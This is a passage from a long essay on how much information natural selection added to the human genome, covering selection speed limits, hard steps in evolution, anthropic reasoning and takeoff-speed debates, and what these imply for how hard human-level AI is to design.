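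Worden gets the number of human generations in this argument wrong. He equates two million years with 10,000 generations, which would make a generation 200 years long. At 25 years per generation, two million years contain 80,000 generations. A tenth of a bit per generation then gives 8,000 bits, or one kilobyte, instead of 1,000 bits. The same rate gives 26,000 bits, or about 3 kilobytes, since the split with chimpanzees. The correction doesn't change his conclusion. Even at three bits per generation, all of them for the brain, 80,000 generations would add 240,000 bits, or 2.4 percent of his 10 million.

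### What sexual reproduction adds

In 1999 the Cambridge physicist David MacKay obtained a far higher limit from a different model. In his model, a genome is a string of G bits, each either good or bad, and fitness is the number of good bits. The population starts with random genomes. Parents mate at random, and each child inherits part of its genome from each parent. In every generation the population doubles, and then the less fit half dies.

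Random genomes of G bits have G/2 good bits on average, with a standard deviation of √G/2. The fitter half averages about 0.8 standard deviations more than the whole population, so the first round of selection adds about 0.4√G good bits, or 4,000 for a genome of 100 million bits. Without sex, gains soon shrink because the survivors descend from ever fewer of the original genomes, and new mutations then allow a gain of only about one bit per generation. Sex restores much of the variation by shuffling the remaining good and bad bits into new combinations, so the next round can bring a similar gain.

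MacKay's model counts good bits, which differ from bits of optimization. Bits of optimization measure how small a share of random genomes would do as well. The model exceeds the older limit of one bit per generation by this measure too. After ten generations, the average genome is about 6.5 standard deviations above the starting average, and only about one random genome in 20 billion is that good. That is 34 bits of optimization, compared with ten under the older limit. After a hundred generations, it is about 2,800 bits.

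The number of deaths is the same as in Kimura's argument, but each death removes more harmful mutations. *Speed Limit and Complexity Bound For Evolution (post summary)* explains why. If individuals carry n harmful mutations on average and mate at random, the better half of the population has about √n fewer than the worse half. With n = 10,000, the death of the worse half therefore lowers the average by something like a hundred mutations instead of one.

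Yudkowsky came across this effect by accident. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007), he assumed that removing each harmful mutation requires one death. On that assumption, with about one bit of selection per generation and one copying error per 100 million letters, selection could preserve at most 100 million meaningful letters, or 25 megabytes. But his simulation of a sexual population did not match the prediction. Wei Dai rewrote the program and found that the amount of information selection can preserve scales as the inverse square of the error rate.

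Under the square-root rule, selection can remove up to about √G errors per generation from a genome of G letters. At an error rate of μ per letter, the genome acquires Gμ new errors per generation, so the two balance at G = 1/μ². For an error rate of 10^-8, G is 10^16 letters, over three million times the length of the human genome. Yudkowsky therefore withdrew his calculation of 25 megabytes. He still thought that roughly one bit per generation fits the observed pace of evolution, since species do not visibly gain thousands of bits per generation.

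Multiplying MacKay's rate by 260,000 generations would overstate the gain, because a model population with a genome of 100 million bits has every bit right after about 25,000 generations, a tenth of the time since the split, and cannot improve further. The total gain is at most the size of the genome, 12.5 megabytes. The model also assumes a favorable start, with half of all copies already having the good version at each position. In a real population most positions hardly vary, and the square-root rule applies only to positions that vary. If 10,000 useful positions varied as they do in the model, the first round would add about 40 good bits. Mutation would have to keep supplying new variants for the gains to continue.

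### Do useful changes add up?

Worden rejects MacKay's result mainly because it assumes that the effects of different bits add up. How a protein folds depends on its amino acids in a complicated way, so nobody could improve a protein steadily by changing its amino acids one at a time in any order. A chain of chemical reactions in a cell needs all of its enzymes, so their contributions to fitness multiply instead of adding. One wrong detail may ruin a whole eye or brain.

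Multiplying contributions to fitness instead of adding them does not by itself restore the one-bit limit. When the fitter half of a population survives, only the ranking of the individuals matters. Ranking them by a product of positive numbers gives the same order as ranking them by the sum of the logarithms, so MacKay's argument still works with logarithms in place of the original contributions. The objection is stronger when a factor can be zero, or when a change is useful in one genome and harmful in another.

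Worden also gives an example in which a new trait requires 40 bits of design and raises fitness by 20 percent. Since 40 correct bits will almost never come together by chance, he divides the trait into ten steps of four bits, each raising fitness by 2 percent. At each step, one individual in 16 has the right four bits by chance, and their share takes about 130 generations to grow to half the population. Ten steps in a row take 1,300 generations, or 0.03 bits per generation. He can think of no way for sex to speed up this spread.

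But sex allows many variants to spread at once, even if it doesn't make any single one spread faster, because variants that began in different individuals can end up in the same descendants. If a thousand independent traits each took one of Worden's four-bit steps at the same time, the population would gain 4,000 bits in 130 generations by his way of counting, or about 31 bits per generation. This would not require an impossible amount of selection. A variant with a 2 percent advantage contributes at most 0.0001 to the variance in relative fitness, so a thousand contribute at most 0.1, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about a third of the average number of offspring.

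*How Can We Measure the Information Created by Natural Selection?* (Peck and Waxman, 2025) uses a model that Stuart Kauffman and his colleagues developed in the 1980s to compare how much selection can achieve when changes are independent and when they all depend on each other. In the model, a population starts with one random genome and changes by single mutations that increase fitness. If the letters of the genome do not interact, the population always reaches the best possible genome, after changing about three quarters of the letters. If every letter influences the effect of every other, the population stops improving after about ln(3L − 1) useful mutations, where L is the number of letters. That is 17 mutations for a bacterium with five million letters, and only 23 for a genome as long as the human one.

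At that point changing any single letter would make things worse, so selection preserves each letter, even though nearly all of them are as random as they were at the start. Peck and Waxman conclude that counting the letters under selection can greatly overstate how much information selection has created. This warning applies to the estimate that selection maintains a tenth of the human genome.

Real genomes lie between the extremes. Worden is right that interactions are everywhere, but many traits depend on large numbers of variants with small effects, and adding those effects is often a fair approximation. One bit per generation is therefore not a firm limit, although interactions may keep actual rates far below MacKay's.

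### A limit that does not assume additivity

*Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution* (Hledík, Barton and Tkačik, 2022) proves a limit that holds whether or not the effects of genes add up. It defines the information that selection adds by comparing how the same population would turn out if it evolved many times with selection and many times without it. If selection always produces the same letters at n positions that would otherwise end up random, it has added 2n bits. If it only makes some letters slightly more likely, it has added a fraction of a bit for each.

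Hledík and colleagues also measure the cost of selection, which is the average over the population of w log2 w, where w is an individual's expected number of offspring divided by the population's average. If half the population has twice the average and the other half has none, the cost is one bit. In the older arguments, the gain in information could not exceed this cost. Hledík and colleagues prove that the gain cannot exceed kN times the cost, where N is the population size and k is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents.

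The factor N appears because weak selection can rely partly on chance to spread a variant. In a population of 100, a new variant has a 1 in 100 chance of reaching fixation by luck alone. Selection could make fixation certain in a single generation by allowing only the one carrier to reproduce. This would add log2(100) = 6.6 bits at a cost of 6.6, or one bit per unit of cost. Weak selection instead lets the variant's frequency drift and slightly raises its odds of fixation. This adds much less information, but the cost falls proportionally more, so the yield can reach 100 bits per unit of cost. Kimura's and Worden's calculations left out this possibility because they treated the spread of variants as deterministic.

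Each weakly favored variant contributes little, so a large gain requires many of them. Hledík and colleagues simulated 40 individuals with 1,000 genetic positions each. Every position had a good and a bad version, and the good one had a 1 percent advantage. Selection shifted the odds at each position by only 0.088 bits, for a total of 88 bits across all positions. It maintained that total against mutation using only 0.0012 bits per generation.

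For humans, they calculate a limit of 600 bits per generation, assuming an effective population of 10,000, k = 2 and a modest cost of 0.03. That rate would be enough to specify a tenth of the genome in a million generations, and would allow 156 million bits over the 260,000 generations since the split. They think humans are unlikely to have reached this rate, because some selection was probably strong and therefore inefficient, and because changing conditions may have reversed earlier gains.

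| Limit | Main assumptions | Bits per generation | Most that selection could add in 260,000 generations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimura, Worden | Selection removes half the offspring; the gain cannot exceed its cost | about 1 | 33 kilobytes |
| MacKay | Additive effects, random mating, abundant variation, 100 million useful bits | thousands at first, then falling | 12.5 megabytes, after only 25,000 generations |
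| Hledík and colleagues | Effective population of 10,000, cost of 0.03 spent entirely on new information | 600 | 20 megabytes |

The lower two limits are so loose that the genomes provide a tighter one. Selection cannot have fixed more information in the functional tenth of the genome than a list of all the changes there would contain, which is two or three megabytes. To add all 17.5 million bits of the smaller estimate, selection would have needed to fix 67 bits per generation, which is within the limit of Hledík and colleagues. Population genetics thus leaves a range from tens of kilobytes to about two megabytes for all traits together. The lower end seems more realistic if one expects strong selection and strong interactions. Kimura and Worden's limit would rule out the upper end, but the other two models permit it.

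### How many mutations there were to choose from

Limits on information concern how well selection can sort variants, but mutation first has to produce them. A human baby has about 70 new single-letter mutations. With 10,000 births in each of 260,000 generations, the human line had 2.6 billion births and 1.8 × 10^11 mutations. Each of the genome's 3 billion letters can change into three others, so there are 9 billion possible single-letter changes. Each change therefore arose about 20 times on average, though some kinds of mutation are much more common than others.

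A useful change can occur twenty times and still fail to spread. With an advantage of 3 percent, each occurrence has a 6 percent chance of fixation, so the chance that at least one of the twenty succeeds is 71 percent. That chance falls to 33 percent with an advantage of 1 percent, and to 4 percent with an advantage of 0.1 percent. The actual population was probably larger than the effective one, which would mean more occurrences, but each would have a correspondingly lower chance of fixation. Most of the possible changes that were slightly useful must therefore have failed to spread, and chance partly determined which ones human ancestors acquired.

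Natural selection tried few possibilities compared with the size of the spaces it searched. There have been about a sixth as many mutations on the human line as there are possible 40-bit strings, so selection must have accumulated improvements to add even a few thousand bits.

The number of trials also matters in a dispute about how language evolved. Bolhuis, Chomsky and colleagues proposed in 2014 that merge, an operation that combines words and phrases into larger units, arose in a single event within the last 200,000 years. Worden assumes that this event required 24 bits of new design and that the breeding population was about 2^13 (8,000) people. He calculates the chance as 2^13 × 2^-24 = 2^-11 and rejects the proposal because he thinks nobody should accept an event with a chance of less than one in a billion. But 2^-11 is one in 2,048, far above that threshold, and it is the chance for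 a single generation. There are 8,000 generations in 200,000 years, so on his assumptions the event should have happened about four times. The proposal may still be wrong for other reasons, and the 24 bits are only a guess.

### Changes that help only in combination

Two particular mutations almost never arose at the same birth. The chance that a baby has one particular new mutation is about 8 in a billion, so the chance of two is about 6 × 10^-17. Over 2.6 billion births, the chance that the pair appeared together even once is roughly one in six million.

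The two changes can also arise one after the other. If the first is useful by itself, it can spread to the whole population, and the second can then arise in any birth. If the first is neutral, it usually disappears, but occasionally its carriers persist long enough for one of them to acquire the second.

In 2008 Rick Durrett and Deena Schmidt calculated the waiting time for such a pair. Suppose the first mutation occurs at rate u1 per genome copy per generation, and the second at rate u2. A neutral lineage has roughly a 1/t chance of lasting t generations. If it does, it typically grows to about t copies, so the second mutation has on the order of t² opportunities to occur. For the second mutation to be likely, the lineage therefore has to last about 1/√u2 generations, which has a probability of about √u2. A population of N individuals has 2N genome copies, so the average wait for the pair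 is about 1/(2N × u1 × √u2) generations.

They applied this to a change in how a gene is controlled. The first mutation destroys a site where a regulatory protein attaches to the DNA, and the second creates a new site. A change to any of about ten letters can spoil the old site, so u1 is about 10^-7, but only one particular change completes the new site, so u2 is about 3 × 10^-9. With N = 10,000, the average wait is almost 9 million generations, or more than 200 million years. In fruit flies, which have much larger populations, a few million years are enough.

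This is the wait for one particular switch at one particular place. A species rarely depends on a single solution, so the number of alternatives matters as much as the wait for each. The chance that a given switch of this kind arose on the human line since the split is about 3 percent. If such a switch would have been useful at any of a thousand places in the genome, about thirty should have arisen, although most would have disappeared before they could spread.

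Two required changes are less likely to occur together if the first is harmful, because its carriers die out sooner and leave less time for the second. The chance also falls quickly as more changes are required. The chance that three specified mutations have occurred in a single birth since the split is about 1 in 10^15. If the mutations instead arise one at a time through neutral intermediates, each additional step lengthens the wait. Human ancestors are therefore very unlikely to have acquired a design that required three or more particular new mutations before any of them was useful. If selection produced human intelligence from an ape's brain in 260,000 generations, there must have been a route on which nearly every step was either useful by itself or one of many that would have worked.

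## Do the millions of years evolution took measure the difficulty of the problem?

The time evolution took to produce human intelligence doesn't necessarily measure how much searching it needed, because time can pass for reasons unrelated to search. Judged by time alone, human intelligence could seem extremely hard to find, since animals had nervous systems for more than 500 million years before any of them did science. But it could also seem easy to find once there are apes, since modern humans evolved from their common ancestor with chimpanzees in only six or seven million years.

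Human intelligence could have come late because the search was hard, because selection for intelligence was weak or absent, because it reduced reproduction more than it helped, or because many changes had to come one after another. Similarly, a thief who needs a year to open a safe might have spent the year trying combinations, but the safe might also have been empty until December, the tools might have cost more than the contents were worth, or there might have been three other doors to get through first. The year measures how hard the combination was to find only if the thief searched all year.

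| Reason for the wait | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Hard search | Animals that would clearly profit from more intelligence rarely evolve it, even over long periods |
| Weak selection | Breeders who select animals for the relevant abilities improve them quickly |
| Costs | Brains grow when food becomes easier to get or early death becomes rarer |
| Sequence | Genetic changes that spread late bring no benefit without those that spread early |

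Little of this evidence exists. Nobody has bred apes for intelligence over thousands of years. Biologists don't know which genetic changes produced human intelligence, so they can't say in what order those changes had to come. There is clearer evidence of the disadvantages of greater intelligence.

### Expensive brains and long chains

The human brain uses about 20 watts, roughly a fifth of what the body uses at rest, and a big head makes birth more dangerous. Our ancestors may have saved the energy elsewhere. *Humans Evolved Weak Muscles to Feed Brain's Growth, Study Suggests* (Vergano, 2014) describes a metabolic study that also compared the strength of people, chimpanzees and monkeys. Human muscles appear to have weakened even faster than brains grew. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough* points out that fire may have helped too, since cooked food takes less energy to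 digest, and argues that nobody can yet say which cause mattered most.

Big brains also take a long time to grow and fill with knowledge. Econlib (2005) summarizes the economist Arthur Robson's argument, which notes that human mortality fell while brain size rose over the last two million years. If our ancestors had died as young as chimpanzees do, hunter-gatherer parents could never have recovered what they invested in a slow-growing child. Larger brains may therefore have been able to evolve only once life was safer. But larger brains could also have made life safer, because people who cooperate and have weapons need less muscle and die less often.

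Yudkowsky stresses in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) that each variant has to become common before selection can favor the next, so a chain of dependent changes would take a long time even if the search were trivial. At the 46,000 years per variant given earlier for a 1 percent advantage, a chain of a hundred such changes would take 4.6 million years, even if every variant arose at the moment it became useful. That is most of the time since the human line split from that of chimpanzees. Progress along such a chain can look sudden even when selection is no stronger. In *Cascades, Cycles, Insight*, Yudkowsky suggests that on the human line one easy improvement happened to bring another within reach, and then another.

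### Was there selection for what makes humans different?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff speeds", that for most of the time there was not. The essay is about whether AI will improve smoothly or in a sudden jump. Some people expect a jump because humans became much more capable than chimpanzees in a few million years. Christiano's reply, which Richard Ngo quotes at length in *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, is roughly as follows.

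Chimpanzees don't leave more descendants by designing technology, doing science or adding to shared knowledge. These activities overlap only partly with what chimpanzees need to do, so there could be simple changes, never favored by selection, that would make chimpanzees much better at them. The value of an ability can also change quickly as a species and its surroundings change. And although intelligence has been enormously useful to humans as a group, selection acts on individuals, who gain little by passing on what they know. A process that steadily improves one quantity can therefore produce a jump in another. AI developers, by contrast, select for usefulness all along, so Christiano expects usefulness to rise more smoothly.

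On this account, the hundreds of millions of years before apes are little evidence of how hard it is to find the abilities that set humans apart, since selection was favoring other traits. This argument is limited, however, because selection presumably did favor memory, perception and learning for most of that time, and human intelligence depends on all of them.

Ngo thinks the argument is plausible but far from conclusive. He gives three possible reasons why other animals have so little culture, with a rough probability that each is the most important. Culture may not be very useful to animals with weaker general and social abilities (40 percent). It may be useful, but selection may not have favored it directly (45 percent). Or it may be too complex for such animals to acquire (15 percent).

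The argument for the first reason depends on how reliably animals copy each other. If a learner copies a skill correctly with probability p, the skill survives on average for 1/(1 − p) attempts. That is 10 attempts at 90 percent and 20 at 95 percent, so a slightly better memory can double how long a skill lasts. Culture might therefore become valuable rather abruptly once other abilities are good enough. A commenter objected that some skills are harder to copy than others, so the number of skills a group can maintain may still grow gradually.

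The case for the second is that language is useless without a listener and listeners have to worry about lies. But altruistic behavior faces similar obstacles and has evolved many times, probably starting among relatives.

The disagreement matters more for the abruptness of AI progress than for this question. If culture was useless to our distant ancestors, or if selection overlooked it, then the hundreds of millions of years before it appeared were not filled with failed attempts to produce it. The long wait would indicate a hard search only if culture was too complex, which Ngo considers the least likely of the three explanations.

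In the comments on *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Rohin Shah says he thinks simple changes must have existed, because humans probably wouldn't have evolved otherwise. Elsewhere in the exchange, Ngo defines a simple change as one that moderate selection for culture could bring about in perhaps 100,000 years. Ngo also proposes a thought experiment in which monkeys are bred for progress toward a technological civilization. Shah expects the monkeys to progress more steadily than humans did, while Ngo leans slightly toward a similar jump. Running the experiment for 100,000 years would nearly settle the matter, but that is impractical.

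### Did each improvement get harder to find?

If intelligence became progressively harder to improve, later advances on the human line should have taken much longer than earlier ones. Yudkowsky argues in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* that they did not. The step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the step to *Homo erectus* from *Australopithecus*, an earlier relative with a brain not much larger than an ape's. Because one can always pick fossils to suit the argument, he also relies on the whole curve of brain size against time, which is either straight or bends slightly upward.

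The curve is weaker evidence than it seems. Brain size is one input to intelligence, and Yudkowsky thinks the difference between humans and chimpanzees lies mostly in algorithms. He infers that brains grew because better algorithms made extra tissue more useful. But selection favors a larger brain whenever the extra tissue adds more descendants than it takes away, so reducing the tissue's drawbacks has the same effect as increasing its benefits. Weaker muscles, cooked food and longer lives could all have produced an upward curve while the algorithms improved slowly or not at all.

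The strength of selection is also unknown. Once our ancestors competed mainly by outwitting each other, brains may have come under far stronger selection than before, and strong selection could have hidden diminishing returns. Yudkowsky replies that a mutation with only a tiny advantage usually dies out instead of spreading through the population, so if the returns to each mutation had fallen very low, evolution would have become very slow however much selection there was. This argument sets a minimum for the reproductive advantage of each change, but not the same minimum for the gain in ability, because a slightly better talker may win mates or allies even if the improvement is of little use for anything else. Yudkowsky grants this for sexual selection, and it also applies to other contests within a group.

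He also points out that no other species rivals humans. With strongly diminishing returns, the leading species should slow down and others should nearly catch up. Chimpanzees should have acquired a protolanguage in the long time it took our ancestors to get from a simple protolanguage to full grammar. Poison, by contrast, is found in many species.

But chimpanzees would catch up only if selection pushed them in the same direction, and Christiano denies that it does. An observer today also might not see the rivals, because they may be extinct. Neanderthals had brains as large as ours and lived until about 40,000 years ago, and researchers still debate whether modern humans drove them to extinction. A species with spears and fire may well prevent another from taking its place, unlike a poisonous frog, which does not prevent other frogs from becoming poisonous.

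The human lineage shows no sign that improvement suddenly became much harder just above the level of an ape. The anatomy fits this, since the human brain looks like an enlarged chimpanzee brain with a bigger prefrontal cortex. Anyone who expects such a rise in difficulty needs other evidence. But the fossils can't show whether returns were constant, rising or gently falling.

### Five locks and a lucky planet

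The argument so far has assumed that what happened on Earth was fairly typical, but it may not have been. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012) considers two possibilities, that human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or that it evolves on only one such planet in 10^1000. Either way, everyone who asks which is true lives on a planet where it evolved. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only worlds where observers evolved contain anyone to look at the record.

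The effect also distorts the timing. Shulman and Bostrom quote an example by the economist Robin Hanson, in which each person has one hour to open five locks in a row by trying combinations at random. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only of those who succeed. In one success, the times from shortest to longest were 18 seconds, 5 minutes, 15 minutes, 17 minutes and 19 minutes. The two easy locks are recognizable, but the times don't show which lock normally takes an hour and which normally takes a hundred.

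A lock that takes 100 hours to open on average has nearly the same small chance of opening in every minute of the hour. If it does open within the hour, it is about equally likely to have opened in any minute, and so is a lock that takes a million years on average. If several such locks must be opened in a row and all of them open within the hour, each takes the same time on average, and the time left over at the end has that same average. The time a hard lock took in a successful run therefore contains almost no information about how hard it was.

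The physicist Brandon Carter had applied this kind of reasoning to evolution in 1983. A hard step, in his sense, is one we would not expect to happen within the time a planet stays habitable. Carter noticed that humans appeared about halfway through the Sun's life, although the pace of evolution has no obvious connection to a star's lifetime. If intelligence typically evolved much faster, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger planet. If it typically takes far longer, it will mostly appear late on the few planets where it evolves at all, as it did on ours. He concluded that at least one step was hard.

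The time life has left on Earth limits how many hard steps there can have been. The chance of completing n hard steps within a time t is proportional to t^n. Life on Earth had about 4.5 billion years before humans, and the brightening Sun leaves it perhaps another 1.1 billion. Among planets where intelligence evolves, the share where it evolves as early as it did on Earth is therefore (4.5/5.6)^n. That is 80 percent for one hard step, about 20 percent for seven and 1 percent for twenty. Carter first proposed one or two steps, when he thought life had five billion years left, and later considered a higher count in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007). So luck may have supplied a handful of steps, but it can't have sped up thousands of small improvements along the way, and ordinary selection must have been enough between the lucky steps.

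### Which rule for observers?

How seriously to take the lucky planet depends on a dispute about probability, which Shulman and Bostrom illustrate with a coin toss. If the coin lands heads, ten people are created, in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, a thousand people are created, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. You know all this and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. The dispute is over what probability you should then assign to heads.

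Under the self-sampling assumption (SSA), you reason as if you were a random member of the group of observers that actually exists. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms, and after tails only one person in a hundred is, so if you find yourself in one of those rooms, the probability of heads is 100/101. Under the self-indication assumption (SIA), you also treat your existence as evidence that there are many observers. This makes tails a hundred times as likely as heads before you look at your room number, and the two equally likely afterwards.

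Applied to evolution, SIA makes it extremely improbable that intelligence is hard to evolve and Earth was lucky. If intelligence evolved easily, there would be 10^1000 times as many planets with observers like us as there would be if it took such luck, and no ordinary evidence could outweigh that factor. Shulman and Bostrom are troubled that so strong a conclusion depends so little on observation. SIA also requires anyone who gives any chance to there being infinitely many observers like us to become certain of it. They also note that moderate difficulty may fit our late arrival and the apparently empty galaxy better than very low difficulty does.

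Under SSA, by contrast, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence either way, so we need evidence that the selection effect doesn't influence. The dispute is unresolved. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) still works on the basic rules and uses the number of planets with life as one of its test cases.

### Crows and octopuses

Our existence required intelligent ancestors but not intelligent crows, so animals outside the human line are fair evidence even under SSA. If crow-like intelligence evolved on only one in a hundred planets with observers, we would be surprised to find it on ours. Finding it should therefore raise the odds that it is common, rather than that rare, by a factor of a hundred.

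Humans and octopuses last had a common ancestor at least 560 million years ago, a tiny wormlike creature with an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless evolved good memories, visual communication and tool use. The line to crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, seem comparable to apes in several respects. There was therefore probably no hard step between early nervous systems and brains of this quality.

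This leaves room for luck both in the origin of the wormlike ancestor and in the step from animals like crows to humans. As far as Shulman and Bostrom know, nervous systems evolved only once, and the wormlike ancestor may have had some inconspicuous feature that later made intelligence possible. Similarly, eyes evolved many times but always with the same family of light-sensitive proteins. A crow's brain may also work in a way that does not extend to human-level abilities, much as a chess program can't be turned into a scientist. Slides by Shulman, published by the research institute MIRI, therefore leave three possibilities open: human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily from such animals, the step from them to humans was hard, or the common ancestor had an unusually extensible brain.

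### Were there any hard steps?

Carter saw no reason why intelligence should have come late if it was easy to evolve. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024) offer a reason in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*. They argue that for most of Earth's history the planet could not have supported humans, or several of the forms of life that had to come before them. Animals, for instance, need oxygen, which photosynthesis took ages to build up. Humans would then have appeared soon after conditions allowed it, and the billions of years would measure how long the planet took to develop those conditions.

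Mills and colleagues also question the usual inference that an evolutionary step was hard if it happened only once. The first organisms to take a step may fill the available niche or destroy the conditions others would need to take it, and later lineages that do take it may die out without a trace. For example, biologists long believed that cells had turned a free-living bacterium into a photosynthetic organelle only once, more than a billion years ago. Then they recognized something very similar in an amoeba, *Paulinella*, whose ancestors acquired their bacterium 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out early, biologists would still believe it had happened only once.

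On human intelligence, Mills and colleagues note that tool use, problem solving and learning from others all occur in other species, and that our ancestors may have eliminated their competitors. They do not claim to have refuted the hard-steps model, and they credit it with one success, the regular spacing of the five most popular candidates for hard steps. These candidates (life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans) came on average 0.84 billion years apart, with a spread of only 0.2 to 0.4 billion. This is weak support, because the model predicts equal gaps only as an average over many planets. On any single planet the gaps should vary by nearly as much as their average length, so the actual gaps are, if anything, too regular.

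*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) defends hard steps but reduces them to two, the genetic code and symbolic language. A code is useless without machinery to interpret it, and in the cell the code also contains the instructions for building that machinery, so the two have to become stable together. Prokopenko and colleagues conjecture that language posed a similar problem, which would put a hard step on the human line, and they don't estimate how improbable that step was. But a few words without grammar may be useful between a mother and child, in which case language could have started small.

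### Was the last step too short to be a lucky one?

Yudkowsky thinks the time evolution took does measure the difficulty of the problem. He argues that if hard steps tend to be spread over a planet's whole history, the interval from *Australopithecus* to *Homo sapiens* is far too short to contain one, and even the roughly fifty million years from mouse-like ancestors to humans probably do not contain one. Shulman and Bostrom use the same model to draw the weaker conclusion that at most one hard step has occurred since our common ancestor with chimpanzees.

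The two conclusions differ because a lucky event can come at the end of a long wait. How lucky it was depends on when it first became possible. Suppose it required an ape like the common ancestor of six million years ago. A hard step would then be equally likely at any time from that point until the habitable period ends, 1.1 billion years from now, and the chance that it would happen in the first six million years would be about 1 in 180. If it had instead been possible since the common ancestor with crows, 300 million years ago, the chance that it would have happened by now would be about 1 in 5, which is unremarkable.

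A forum post, *Computation complexity of AGI design*, describes how such an event might happen. In its scenario, brains have an easy part, which selection improves gradually, and a hard part, for which early animals have only a crude substitute. The hard part then appears by luck, and selection adapts the rest of the brain to it. The hard part would be a short design that was extremely hard to find. By the earlier estimate, a design needing three particular mutations at once has about 1 chance in 10^15 of arising on the human line. That does not rule out the scenario, because Earth could be a lucky planet where something that improbable happened. But there is no positive evidence for such an event, and a gradual route explains the enlarged ape brain at least as well.

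For the step from ape to human, the six or seven million years therefore probably overstate the difficulty of the search. Long generations, the slow spread of each variant, the high energy needs of brain tissue and a late change in what selection favored can account for most of that time. The years would understate the difficulty only if the step depended on a single, very lucky event, which is plausible only under SSA and only if the event had been possible long before there were apes. We can't make a similar judgment about the time before the lineages of crows and octopuses split, because the record would look the same to us today whether the origin of the first nervous systems was easy or nearly impossible.

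## Do researchers have to find the same short design that evolution found?

The two megabytes of possibly functional changes are instructions for editing an ape's genome. Like a software patch, they are useful only to someone who has the original. Nobody knows how to build a chimpanzee's brain, so a short set of edits doesn't by itself bring human-level AI any closer.

Researchers start from existing AI systems, and the length that matters to them is the conditional description length of human-level AI given those systems. A detour through an ape gives a rough upper limit:

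length(human-level AI, given existing systems) ≤ length(ape brain, given existing systems) + length(edit to the ape brain)

The genetic comparison gives an estimate of only the last term. If existing systems already resembled an ape's brain in design, the term before it would be small and the original inference would hold. Otherwise, the route through an ape-like design is long, and the length of any direct route is unknown.

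The direct route could be much longer than two megabytes. An ape already learns throughout its life, often from a handful of examples. It controls a body, and it has drives that make it explore and watch other apes. The genetic edit builds on all of this, but an AI system may need any missing parts added. The edit also works only through the development of an embryo. A mutation that keeps the precursors of cortical neurons dividing for a few more days may produce a larger cortex, but a machine has no such cells.

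The direct route could also be shorter, for several reasons. Much of the edit concerns skin, bones and the immune system. Where it enlarges something, a programmer may only have to change one number. Existing systems already have some of what the edit supplied, above all language. And many different designs might count as human-level AI, of which the edit leads to only one.

It is also possible that most of the difficulty is in finding what humans share with chimpanzees. *Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?*, from the online textbook Neural Networks and Deep Learning, considers whether these shared abilities and genes hold most of the key to intelligence, which would make the human brain a minor upgrade. It leans towards the opposite view, that the most interesting principles are in the difference, but acknowledges that it has no compelling argument for this. If the upgrade is minor,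 most of what researchers have to find is in the shared part, which the genetic comparison leaves out.

### What the genome seems to specify

In a conversation with the blogger Scott Alexander about whether an AI could acquire human morality from a human upbringing, Yudkowsky estimated that 7.5 megabytes of the genome describe the wiring of the whole brain. Yudkowsky started from 750 megabytes, discarded 90 percent as DNA without a function, and assigned a tenth of the remaining 75 megabytes to the brain. Discarding 90 percent agrees with the evidence about how much DNA selection maintains, but the tenth for the brain is a guess, and the true share could easily be several times larger.

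Even 75 megabytes would be far too little to list the connections in a human brain. Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, compare humans with the worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. A table of which neurons connect takes 302 × 302 bits, or 11 kilobytes, and the worm's genome could hold 25 megabytes. The human cortex has about 10 billion neurons, and listing their connections would take at least 10^15 bits, more than 100,000 times the capacity of the human genome. The genome must therefore contain rules for growing and wiring a brain, while experience and chance determine the details.

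Steve Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, replied to Yudkowsky that 7.5 megabytes of such rules would look much like an ordinary machine-learning project. He expects them to contain several learning algorithms, the layout of the networks that use them, settings that vary with place and age, code that computes rewards, and miscellaneous functions such as reflexes and heart regulation. Programmers routinely write code for most of these things. Yudkowsky had argued that training a huge network would never reproduce the evolved 7.5 megabytes. Byrnes thinks it doesn't have to, because engineers would write the innate part themselves and training would play the role of childhood learning.

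Researchers could also leave out much of the brain's design, such as the instructions for which muscles to contract in order to vomit, which an AI doesn't need. In *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety series just finished*, Byrnes says that understanding the brain well enough to build something similar is dramatically easier than understanding it completely.

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. According to his post *Two subsystems*, more than 90 percent of it, including the cortex, learns from scratch. The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and the brainstem, is mostly innate and steers the learning. The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone took up this idea in December 2025 in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain*. Patel had wondered how evolution could have put so much into so small a genome. If much of what it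 found consists of reward functions, which tell the learning part what to aim for, the puzzle shrinks, because a reward function can be a single line of Python code. A thousand lines of 40 characters each take 40 kilobytes, about half a percent of Yudkowsky's estimate. (Patel gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, which is four times too high, so the puzzle was worse than he thought.)

Marblestone's example is the fear of spiders. An innate circuit makes a person flinch when something small, dark and fast moves towards the body. Other neurons learn to predict the flinch from whatever the cortex has come to represent. After enough experience, the sentence "there's a spider on your back" triggers the same reaction, although the genome contains nothing about sentences. A short innate rule therefore applies to situations that never arose during evolution.

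*The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*, Marblestone's essay in Asterisk, offers some evidence from a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, which found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This would make sense if those regions contain many special-purpose circuits, each needing its own cell types to connect correctly, while the cortex repeats one general scheme. But counting cell types doesn't show what the circuits compute, and Marblestone says the theory's details are far from validated.

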